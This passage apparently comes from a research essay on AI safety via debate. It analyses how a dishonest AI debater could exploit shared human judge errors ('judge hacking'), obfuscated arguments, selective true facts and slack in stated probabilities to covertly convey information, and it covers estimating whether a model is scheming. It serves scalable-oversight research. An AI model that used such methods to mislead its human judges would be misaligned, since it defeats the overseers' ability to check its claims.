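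These results also contain a hint about shared error. If all 48 questions were equally hard and people erred independently, luck alone would give their individual scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, it was 4 points. Scores can bunch together this tightly if people tend to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Assuming that people differ little in ability, the implied correlation between two people's errors is

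ρ ≈ 1 − (48 × 0.04²) / (0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.6

The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, and the numerator is the part of that variance still due to luck once the question is fixed. At a correlation of 0.6, a panel of any size counts as fewer than two independent judges. Because the published standard deviation is rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. The standard deviation was 6 points among people who also had the research questions, so their scores show no clear sign of shared error, although differences in ability could be hiding it.

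Nobody argued against the AI in this experiment, so it did not test debate. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about stronger methods. But the experiment suggests that judges who know, or can guess, which answer a trusted AI favours may share a bias before any debate begins.

### Do errors follow prior beliefs?

People with different beliefs might make different mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, GPT-4o defended one answer, which was right half the time.

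| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In the paper's headline figures, debate led consultancy in final accuracy by 15.2 points among mainstream believers and 4.7 among sceptics. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead was larger among mainstream believers mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

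This is weak evidence that errors cluster by belief, since the two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. But equally accurate groups can still make different mistakes. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject it while a sceptic accepts it, and on another claim the sceptic could be the one who errs. Average accuracy wouldn't show this difference, so the two groups would have to be compared claim by claim.

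The groups seemed to respond differently to a consultant who was wrong. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream believers kept their answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. An unopposed AI could therefore persuade mainstream believers to give up a correct answer more often than not. Rahman and colleagues found no significant interaction between belief and method (p = 0.13), so it is less certain that belief changes the method's effect.

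### Mistakes that debate corrected

Among mainstream believers, debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from preserving right answers, seemingly because an opponent was present. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that 13% of this group's initially right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. The two methods corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate, about 43% for debate and 42% for consultancy.

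Some of that advantage may have come from the choice of judges. Rahman and colleagues selected 51 of the 68 people who had already taken part in consultancy, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully, rather than assigning people to debate at random. This selection doesn't explain why judges improved from before a debate to after it, though less careful judges might have improved less. The judges were also right more than 60% of the time before the debates, so many of the mistakes that debate corrected may have been ones that only a minority made.

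Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment comes closer to testing a mistake that most people shared. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate, before they talked to the model. On questions where the model was wrong and most people followed it, these participants were more accurate than the others (p < 0.001). The opposing argument apparently weakened their shared deference to the model. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they found no significant improvement across all questions. They also found no loss of accuracy where the model was right, although participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

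The clearest favourable case is the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from below one half, the threshold that decides a majority vote, to above it. Accuracy started low partly because the experiment was designed so that about half the judges held a false belief about the general topic. The accuracy figures are averages over many questions, so they don't show how many questions went from a wrong majority to a right one.

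## How can a small shared error decide a whole debate?

The accuracy figures in these experiments are averages over questions the experimenters chose, but in a recursive debate the debaters choose which question the judge answers. A claim may rest on thousands of leaf questions, but the judge answers only one, and a debater who knows where judges go wrong will try to end the debate on a question they are likely to get wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who wins. It matters more whether the dishonest side can reach even one question that the judge will get wrong in its favour.

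### One wrong answer among 128

Suppose an honest debater defends a true claim by splitting it into two smaller true claims, and the opponent chooses which one to dispute. The honest debater then splits that claim, and they continue this way for seven levels in total. The opponent's choices can lead to any of 2⁷ = 128 leaf questions, so the honest debater is certain to win only if the judge would answer all 128 correctly.

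Suppose that judges share an error on 1% of leaf questions, and that these questions fall independently across the tree. The probability that none of the 128 is among them is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 0.28. An opponent who knows where the errors are therefore wins a wrong verdict in about 72% of these debates, even though the same judge would be 99% accurate on randomly drawn leaf questions.

The result is very different if the 1% is random error and five judges vote. The majority is wrong only when at least three of the five slip on the same question, which has a probability of

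10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The chance that the panel would get any of the 128 questions wrong is therefore at most 128 × 0.00000985, or about 0.13%. Even this overstates the opponent's chance of winning, because the opponent would have to predict which question the panel would get wrong. With shared error, however, all five judges give the same wrong answer, and the opponent still wins 72% of the time.

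The table shows how often such an opponent wins in trees of other sizes.

| Levels | Leaf questions | Shared error on 1% | Shared error on 0.1% | Shared error on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 128 | 72% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The opponent's chance of winning a debate with 128 leaves would stay below 5% only if judges shared an error on no more than about one question in 2,500. With twenty levels, as for the list of a million numbers, the limit would be about one in 20 million.

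These figures assume that the errors are independent. If judges got every question wrong in 1% of debates and none wrong in the rest, the opponent would win only 1% of debates. An adversary who could choose where the errors fell would need only one per tree, or 0.78% of all questions, to win every debate. So with an error rate of about 1%, the opponent could win almost any share of debates, depending on how the errors are distributed. A bias about one subject would probably cause errors mainly in debates on that subject, whereas a habit such as misreading double negatives could cause them in any debate. Nobody has measured which pattern human errors follow more closely.

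### What the dishonest debater needs to know

The dishonest debater can steer the debate even when the honest one picks the branches. In the earlier example of adding up a list, Alice falsely claimed a total of 110 instead of 100 and chose where to hide the extra 10. Suppose a smudge makes almost everyone read the sixth number, 9, as 19. Alice puts the excess in the second half of the list, then in the fifth and sixth numbers, then in the sixth. Bob has to challenge the false subtotal each time, because he would lose by challenging a true one. His correct play leads him to the smudged number, which the judge reads as 19, so the judge rules for Alice.

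This is harder than attacking a true claim, because an attacker can use any leaf on which the judge rejects the truth, whereas Alice needs a leaf on which the judge accepts the specific falsehood her total requires.

To exploit a shared error, the opponent has to know something about the judge. If it picked among the 128 leaves blindly, it would hit a shared error only 1% of the time. Even rough knowledge lets it succeed much more often. Suppose the opponent suspects four in five of the questions that judges get wrong, along with one in twenty of those they get right. If it chooses at random among the questions it suspects, it wins about 14% of the time.

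A debater could acquire this knowledge in training by learning which debates it wins. But some judge hacking can occur without training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes debates between language models that use best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N candidate outputs and a selection step keeps the highest-scoring one. Choosing among ten candidates was enough to produce judge hacking in some cases, but it also raised accuracy by 20 to 40%.

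### The case for worst-case robustness

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols: A Call for Solutions* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, according to Carro and colleagues. The paper also argues that worst-case robustness is crucial, meaning that the judge has to be reliable on every claim an adversary could steer the debate towards.

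Carro and colleagues report a jury as the remedy. Voudouris, Witte and Akata defend it on theoretical grounds. They expect a diverse jury to reduce judge hacking, but predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. They leave open how to use the judges' confidence, how diverse the jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

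In the 128-leaf example, if a diverse jury removed nine in ten of the shared errors, the majority would be wrong on only 0.1% of leaf questions. The opponent's chance of defeating a true claim would then fall from 72% to 12%, which is a large improvement but still means that about one true claim in eight would lose.

Experiments with human judges have hardly tested the worst case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their encouraging results concern average performance. Debaters in the experiments on detective stories and COVID-19 also had to argue about whatever the researchers gave them. A debater might have done much better if it could have searched a hundred related claims for the one that people most reliably get wrong.

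### Misleading a judge with true statements

A debater can also use only true statements to mislead a judge who reasons well. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show this with a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and both debaters know all of them. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, for N turns each. They never lie, because the judge could check a false statement and penalise it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for all the facts, updates them by Bayes' rule, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting belief.

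If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater alone can reveal them all, and the debate gives the right answer. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge's belief can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose that a machine works only if all four of its parts are sound, and the judge knows that nine in ten parts of this kind are faulty. The machine does work, but each debater has only three turns. The honest debater shows that three of the parts are sound, while the opponent makes true but irrelevant remarks about the paint. The judge then puts the probability that the machine works at 10%, which is the chance that the fourth part is sound. If sound parts were rarer, this probability would be closer to zero.

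Something similar can happen when one side has many modest pieces of evidence and the other has a few striking ones. In Kovařík and Carey's version with independent evidence, each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and each debater reveals its strongest facts first. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely. The true answer has ten facts in its favour, each of which doubles its odds, and the false answer has two, each of which multiplies its odds by five. All the evidence together favours the true answer by 1,024 to 25, a probability of about 98%. But after two turns each, the odds are 4 to 25, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of only 14%. The true answer pulls ahead only after five turns each, when its probability reaches 56%.

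A larger panel reading the same transcript would reach the same 14%. Kovařík and Carey construct these failures as worst cases, but they suspect that failures like these might become the norm if the judge also started with biased probabilities.

They suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But this test would fail in the machine example. The opponent can avoid mentioning the fourth part whether it speaks first or second, so the judge is wrong both times.

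The judge in this model updates on the facts but doesn't consider why a debater chose them, a weakness that a real judge might not have. A shrewder judge would wonder why the opponent spent three turns on the paint. If the fourth part were faulty, the opponent could have won by showing it, so the opponent's silence about that part is good evidence that it is sound. But this reasoning works only if the judge can count on the opponent to find any fault.

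Some evidence from model judges also suggests that an opponent limits the damage from selection. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed parts of an image. When the judge did not learn during the experiment, consultancy became less accurate as the agent choosing what to reveal grew more capable, but debate did not. However, debate barely outperformed combining the same judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image. The opponent seems to have done more to prevent exploitation than to improve on what the judge could do without debaters. The setting was also favourable because the judge saw what both sides had chosen, whereas the outcome of a recursive debate can depend on a single leaf.

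### When neither debater can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even if the judge would answer every leaf question correctly. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

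Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number formed by multiplying two primes. The honest debater says that the number can be factored, and supports this with a test that shows a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. They don't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. In their physics problems, they found no comparable way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

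They also show how a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F using only logic. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. A similar trick splits each of them in two again. After seven levels there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false. The judge may be able to assess all 128 correctly, but the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge, with a 1 in 128 chance of picking the false one.

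In the earlier tree, an example of judge hacking, all 128 of the honest debater's claims were true, and the opponent knew which one the judge would reject. A better judge would solve that problem but would not help with an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution to obfuscation. Under certain assumptions about the stability of the argument, its protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. Buhl and colleagues treat obfuscated arguments and the quality of human input as separate problems, and a safety argument based on debate needs a solution to both.

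Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. On the claims they didn't break down further, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. But if 30 independent claims must all be true and each has a probability of 96%, the conclusion has only a 29% chance of holding. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A common reluctance to go above 95% does little harm elsewhere, but here it could decide the debate.

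### Can the honest debater warn the judge?

The honest debater can also see the mistake that judge hacking exploits and warn the judge about it, which should sometimes work. Suppose the leaf question is whether two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Many people say no, but the answer is yes. The honest debater can say that intuition is misleading here and point out that 23 people form 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of matching. A judge who follows the calculation will find that the chance of at least one match is just over one half.

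But a dishonest debater can give the same warning about a group of ten people, where intuition is right. Ten people form only 45 pairs, and the chance of a match is about 12%. "This is the famous birthday puzzle, and your intuition is wrong" sounds equally convincing in both cases. The warning helps a judge who can check the calculation, but a judge who abandons intuition whenever a debater advises it can be talked out of a correct answer.

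In the 128-leaf example, if true warnings correct nine in ten of the shared errors, the opponent's chance of winning falls from 72% to 12%. But if false warnings also mislead judges on 1% of the questions they would otherwise get right, the opponent's chance rises to about 75%, slightly higher than with no warnings. Whether allowing warnings helps therefore depends on how well judges can reject false ones.

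The honest debater must also know what the judge is getting wrong, which the honest side in Irving and Askell's informal debate did not. It also needs time to warn the judge, and it has none if the judge answers the leaf question as soon as the debaters reach it. Even if the rules allow more argument, the claims that support the warning become new questions on which the judge can err.

Kovařík and Carey describe how a dishonest debater can exploit a time limit by raising an unlikely but serious problem that the honest debater can rebut only by revealing several further facts. Answering a one-turn accusation can thus take many turns. They also consider a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but note that this may be harder to judge than the original question. Barnes and Christiano's readers discussed the same idea for obfuscated arguments. One objection was that an expert's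 suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and so be hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

The limited evidence suggests that specific rebuttals help more than general caution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a weakened language-model judge and gave the first debater an extra turn to answer its critic. This judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without the extra turn. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* cites research on human readers in which generic warnings and AI labels were not enough to protect them from misleading content. In the paper's own experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence identified the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an honest debater should point the judge to physical evidence, such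 as the heel marks in the carpet, rather than complain about the opponent's rhetoric.

The honest debater may also avoid the trap by defending the claim with a different argument. If each argument has 128 leaves and a 72% chance of containing a shared error, the chance that five unrelated arguments all contain one is about 20%, and for ten it is about 4%. This works only if the honest debater knows the judges' weaknesses as well as the opponent does and the arguments are unrelated. If the judges are biased about the subject itself, the same bias may affect every argument for the true claim.

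## Which judge errors do the existing theorems about debate tolerate?

The main theorems about debate tolerate random error and small shifts in people's answers. Some also allow a limited share of wrong answers if the argument has enough redundancy. None protects against judges who are wrong on the questions that decide the outcome, because they all define the correct answer by what the judges would say. They show only that a debate returns M(H), the output of the verifier computation M with judge H, and this output can be wrong.

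Like Buhl and colleagues, Irving separates whether M can be trusted from whether debate reproduces it, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. He calls M the "unaccelerated computation", since a debate is a shortcut through it. Safety then depends on whether all perturbations of M are safe, and on whether training for debate produces one of them. Requiring all perturbations to be safe is stricter than requiring M's output to be true, and is presumably needed because training will never reproduce M exactly. Irving adds that systematic human bias can make the first condition fail, regardless of the second.

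### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves the best-known result for judges who don't always agree. In the simplest version of the protocol, Alice writes out every step of the procedure M, including the answers she expects people to give. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater does little more work than M itself requires, and the judge does far less.

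A second version treats each human answer as random, like that of a person picked at random from a population. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes. The two debaters then generate a random number by each picking a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, adding the two, and dropping any whole part, so that neither can steer the result. They record a yes if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and a no otherwise. Bob can challenge Alice's probability at any step. Many people then answer that one question, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from what she stated. If Bob never challenges, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

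The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and gives a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

Alice therefore wins by predicting what people think of the study, whether or not they are right. Suppose the study is sound, but three quarters of people wrongly think it has a flaw. Alice must say 75% to win, and a debater who says 5% because the study is sound will lose. In this theorem, a debater is "honest" if they report H accurately.

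### Small shifts and complete reversals

Small errors in the stated probabilities could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much its output can change when the judge changes. For any other judge H′,

|P(M with H says yes) − P(M with H′ says yes)| < K × (largest change in P(yes) on any one question)

The smaller K is, the less sensitive M is to the judge. If M asks people one of 100 questions, chosen at random, and returns the answer, K is about 1. Shifting the chance of a yes by one percentage point on every question shifts the chance that M returns yes by one point. M is far more sensitive if it asks all 100 questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. If people are certain to say no to every question, that number is zero, which is even. Raising the chance of a yes from 0 to 1%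 on each question raises the chance of an odd number from 0 to 43%.

The condition depends on the largest change on any single question, so it is useful when every answer changes a little but not when a few answers reverse completely. The table compares two versions of M, both with K of about 1. One returns the answer to a question chosen at random from 100, and the other always returns the answer to question 7.

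| Change in the judges | Limit set by the condition | Actual change, random question | Actual change, question 7 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer shifts by 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| The answer to question 7 reverses | 100 points | 1 point | 100 points |

A complete reversal may be harmless, as it nearly is for the random question. But the condition gives the same limit of 100 points in both cases, which excludes no possible outcome.

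The theorem tolerates some shared error. Suppose M would output yes 80% of the time with unbiased judges, K is 1, and a bias shared by everyone lowers the chance of a yes by 8.6 percentage points on every question, which was the average effect of the rhetorical tricks in the detective-story experiment. M still outputs yes at least 71.4% of the time, above the two thirds the theorem requires. An honest Alice then wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate makes the majority result more reliable. If K were 3, the same bias could lower M's rate of yes outputs to 54.2%, and the theorem would no longer apply.

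This tolerance depends on the protocol using the share of people who say yes. If it used a majority verdict on each question instead, the tolerance would disappear where opinion is closely divided. With a large panel, a small shift in that share, which the theorem covers, can reverse the verdict, and the theorem doesn't cover reversals.

### What the query bound costs

The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K² but not with the length of M. This saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps. The constant is also large. With K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million answers to the challenged question, because the proof requires measuring the share of yes answers to within a fraction of a percentage point. (The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different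 constants.) A practical version would have to accept a looser margin. Asking more people measures H more precisely but doesn't remove any bias in H.

Any margin also leaves the debaters some freedom. With K = 1, Alice can be off by almost 1/600 at every step and still expect to survive a challenge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this slack to convey information about something the judge was never asked to decide, and still win with the correct answer. The information in each step is tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. They suggest having the opponent also look for deviations that persist over several steps, which reduces the opportunity but doesn't eliminate it. Their result concerns what a transcript reveals, and they don't measure how transcripts affect people. If a slanted transcript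 did influence people's later judgements, it would influence everyone who read it, and so create a new shared error even though the verdict was correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that H is probably flawed and that random answers address this only partly. They ask whether debate could work with a judge who makes arbitrary mistakes on a limited set of questions. Irving's 2025 protocol for a bounded error fraction addresses this problem.

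### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out all of M, which is impossible when the full argument is too large. Recursive debate avoids this but is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the efficiency of recursion without that vulnerability. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.

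Suppose Alice claims that most published studies show that a drug works, and Bob puts the probability of this at 30%. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, each saying that a particular study is sound and favourable, and Bob gives probabilities for these. If they imply a 90% chance that most studies are favourable, they contradict his earlier 30%. Alice can say that the 30% was too low and collect a reward proportional to the gap. She then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they repeat the process for that subclaim. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and Bob receives a penalty that depends on how far his probability was from the judge's answer. The rewards grow from round to round, so Bob loses whatever he gained from misleading early estimates when the inconsistency is exposed.

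Bob doesn't need to find the flaw in a false argument. If one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither of them knows which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then can't reliably point to a subclaim for which his estimate is badly wrong.

This creates a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can also express mild doubt about every part of a correct argument. If the argument needs all its parts, these doubts add up. The theorem therefore guarantees her a good result only if the argument is stable. Suppose that each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, with the errors related in any way whatever. The argument is ρ-stable if

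P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Stability is a condition for usefulness rather than safety. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose with a true claim, but Bob can still stop her from gaining by false claims if he has enough computing power. The original 2025 version defined stability differently, as (ε, ρ)-stability, using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

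### What stability does about shared error

Suppose that 60 of 90 studies favour the drug. Favourable studies would lose their majority only if at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, were wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead required all 60 to be right, ρ would be 60. The table shows how likely each conclusion is to fail when every favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| What the conclusion needs | Studies fail independently | All 60 fail together | Worst possible pattern |
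|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 studies right | 45% | 1% | 60% |
| Fewer than 15 of the 60 wrong | less than one in a quadrillion | 1% | 4% |

Shared error does no extra harm to an argument that needs every part, since one failure would have ruined it anyway. It does great harm to an argument that relies on redundancy (see the second row). The worst pattern divides the parts into four groups of 15, and the parts in each group all fail together 1% of the time.

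The current definition of stability already allows for this, because its 4% limit covers every pattern of error. But the 1% in the example is an average over cases in which the common flaw exists and cases in which it doesn't. Suppose that all 60 studies used the same faulty blood test, and none of the people judging them know this. They are then wrong about all 60. In the theorem, their answers count as the truth, so an honest debate concludes that the drug works.

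Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice loses at once if her argument's sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false answer after d levels, when the judge steps in. This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

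Li and colleagues use this to catch lies, but the same calculation limits the judge errors that an argument can tolerate. With ρ = 4 and one level, errors on less than a quarter of the supporting answers can't change the conclusion, wherever they fall. With two levels, an adversary would need to corrupt the evidence from 15 studies in each of 15 areas, or 225 of 3,600 answers, which is one in 16. The limit is one in 64 with three levels and one in 16,384 with seven. The earlier debate with 128 leaves fits the same formula. Each of its claims needed both of its subclaims, so ρ was 2, and after seven levels one wrong answer in 128 was enough to change the conclusion.

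Stability therefore protects M(H) against a limited fraction of shared errors. Whether it protects the honest debater is less clear. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice may lose only one debate in 64 when she defends a false claim, so the protocol has to run 300 times to catch her about 99% of the time. One loss is enough to show that her claim is false, because in the theorem an honest Alice never loses.

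Suppose Alice's claim is true and judges share an error on 1% of the supporting answers. This is less than one in 64, so M(H) is still correct. But if Alice tells the truth about every answer, each run has about a 1% chance of ending on an answer where the judge wrongly disagrees with her, and over 300 runs she has a 95% chance of losing at least once. To win, she has to know which answers the judge gets wrong and agree with the judge about them. A stable argument lets her give up a few supporting answers and still defend the conclusion, provided the limit on ρ leaves some slack.

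Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a related idea to do without the second debater. They assume that M's output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. One AI can then prove its result to a verifier who spot-checks a few answers. They suggest making tasks satisfy this assumption by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority. Both would reduce random error, but taking the majority would not remove a mistake that everyone shares, and rephrasing could remove it only if it depends on the wording.

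### Could the estimator block a trap question?

UK AISI lists as an open problem whether Bob, the estimator in prover-estimator debate, could prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias. He currently has no incentive to, because he does best in the last round by predicting the judge's answer. If he expects the judge to be fooled, his best estimate is the mistaken answer, so knowing about a bias helps him protect his score without making the verdict more accurate.

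If Bob could veto questions, a dishonest Bob could veto exactly those that would expose him. The protocol would need some way to tell a justified veto from an abusive one without asking the people whose bias is in dispute. If the argument is stable, the rules might still allow Bob a few vetoes without asking for reasons, because Alice could lose a few of her 60 studies and still have a majority. This wouldn't help when the same bias affects most of the evidence.

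The Institute also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, someone has to decide what a vague question means before anyone can present evidence on it, and a wrong interpretation makes all the later evidence irrelevant. The current theorems assume that everyone knows where these points are, which the Institute considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It asks whether debate could have an equivalent of error correction in computing, where engineers build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The classic constructions need the parts to fail more or less independently, so shared human error would also be an obstacle to this approach.

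### When very few judgements decide

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. Their main theorem is that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input size for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of helpful information for each input size. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read about 20.

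The proof uses the same kind of cross-examination as doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a computation consists of about a million simple logical steps, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, the step's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23. The verdict depends on whether that one step is correct.

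Random errors are easy to correct because the judge reads so few bits. A judge who misreads each bit 1% of the time has a 21% chance of making at least one mistake in 23 bits. Reading every bit five times and taking the majority reduces this to about 0.02% and takes only 115 readings. This repetition would not remove shared errors in the three bits that matter.

In theory, a judge who reads less need not be more easily fooled, because the debate returns M(H) however few questions the judge answers, and M(H) can be right even if some of H's answers are wrong. But this works only if the honest debater knows how H would answer every question. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes debaters of unlimited power and a judge who reads every bit correctly, and leaves human value judgements as an open problem. With real debaters, a person who reads only the disputed study out of 90 drug studies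 can decide the whole debate by misjudging it, whereas the same mistake might not change the result if they had read all 90.

A good argument on the other side is that a developer with 1,000 hours of expert time could spend it on one disputed question instead of a thousand, and let the experts run a new experiment or look for the bias themselves. This could remove shared errors that come from haste or ignorance. It would do less about errors that survive reflection, as when people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues trusted wrong AI answers more after researching them.

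*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the human checker, in a setting with one AI and no opponent. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. By the union bound, the sum of such error rates limits the chance of at least one error, even when errors are correlated. In a debate, however, the rates would have to hold for the questions that a dishonest debater selects.

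### Combining evidence that may fail together

So far, the rule for combining the answers has been simple, such as "all of these must be true" or "most of these must be true". Bowkis and colleagues argue that many important conclusions don't have this form. Their main example is an estimate of the probability that a new AI model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence might be ten research papers, each of which lowers the estimate somewhat, but they might all rely on the same unstated assumption about how models work.

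Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that each of ten papers would certainly be reassuring about a safe model but has only a 50% chance of being reassuring about a scheming one. If all ten are reassuring and independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the assumption they share is false, and all ten would then be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming, the probability is about 9%. A judge who treats the papers as independent therefore underestimates the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 90, even if every paper is correct about its own results and the judge assesses each one accurately.

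Bowkis and colleagues say debate has trouble with this because it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the answers to the subclaims settle the conclusion. In their example, each subclaim has only a probability, and the conclusion depends on how those probabilities are related. Checking the papers two at a time may not reveal the relation. For example, two coin tosses give three facts: whether the first coin lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

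Prover-estimator debate is only an apparent exception. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims as well as for each one separately, so he could say that ten papers are likely to be either all right or all wrong. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and 60 have more than a billion billion, so the theorem applies only when each claim has a small, fixed number of subclaims. The judge also rules only on the single question at the end, never on how the subclaims are related. And the theorem assumes that every subclaim has a definite answer, which the judge would give if asked, so Bob's probabilities describe his uncertainty about the judge's answers, not the judge's uncertainty about the world.

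One way to reduce the problem is to use less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose training an AI to condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring it by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from those results. People would then have fewer relations to check. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, a faithful summary would contain it too. Bowkis and colleagues point out a similar trade-off in having an AI select the most important papers: people would have less difficulty combining the evidence, but they would have to trust the AI's selection.

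UK AISI asks if debate could itself settle whether two pieces of evidence are independent. This might work when they share a source that is easy to recognise once someone points it out, such as a dataset that two papers both use. It seems less promising when the shared source is an assumption that most people in the field accept, because the judges would probably accept it too.

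## Can a protocol be built to survive a limited share of wrong judgments?

All the theorems so far assume the judge's answers are correct. In his 2025 essay, Irving built a protocol on his weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on a limited share of questions, without knowing which ones. The protocol lets the opponent overturn that share of the answers, so a claim passes only if it would pass no matter which answers are wrong. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it rejects many true claims, and nobody has yet shown how to run it with realistic debaters.

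### Letting the opponent rewrite answers

Irving starts with a verifier computation N that would be safe if the human oracle H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Because people share errors, N(H) is not safe in practice. To repair it, he looks for an assumption about people that is believable, that experiments can check, and that is strong enough to prove something. His candidate, claim G, is

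Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

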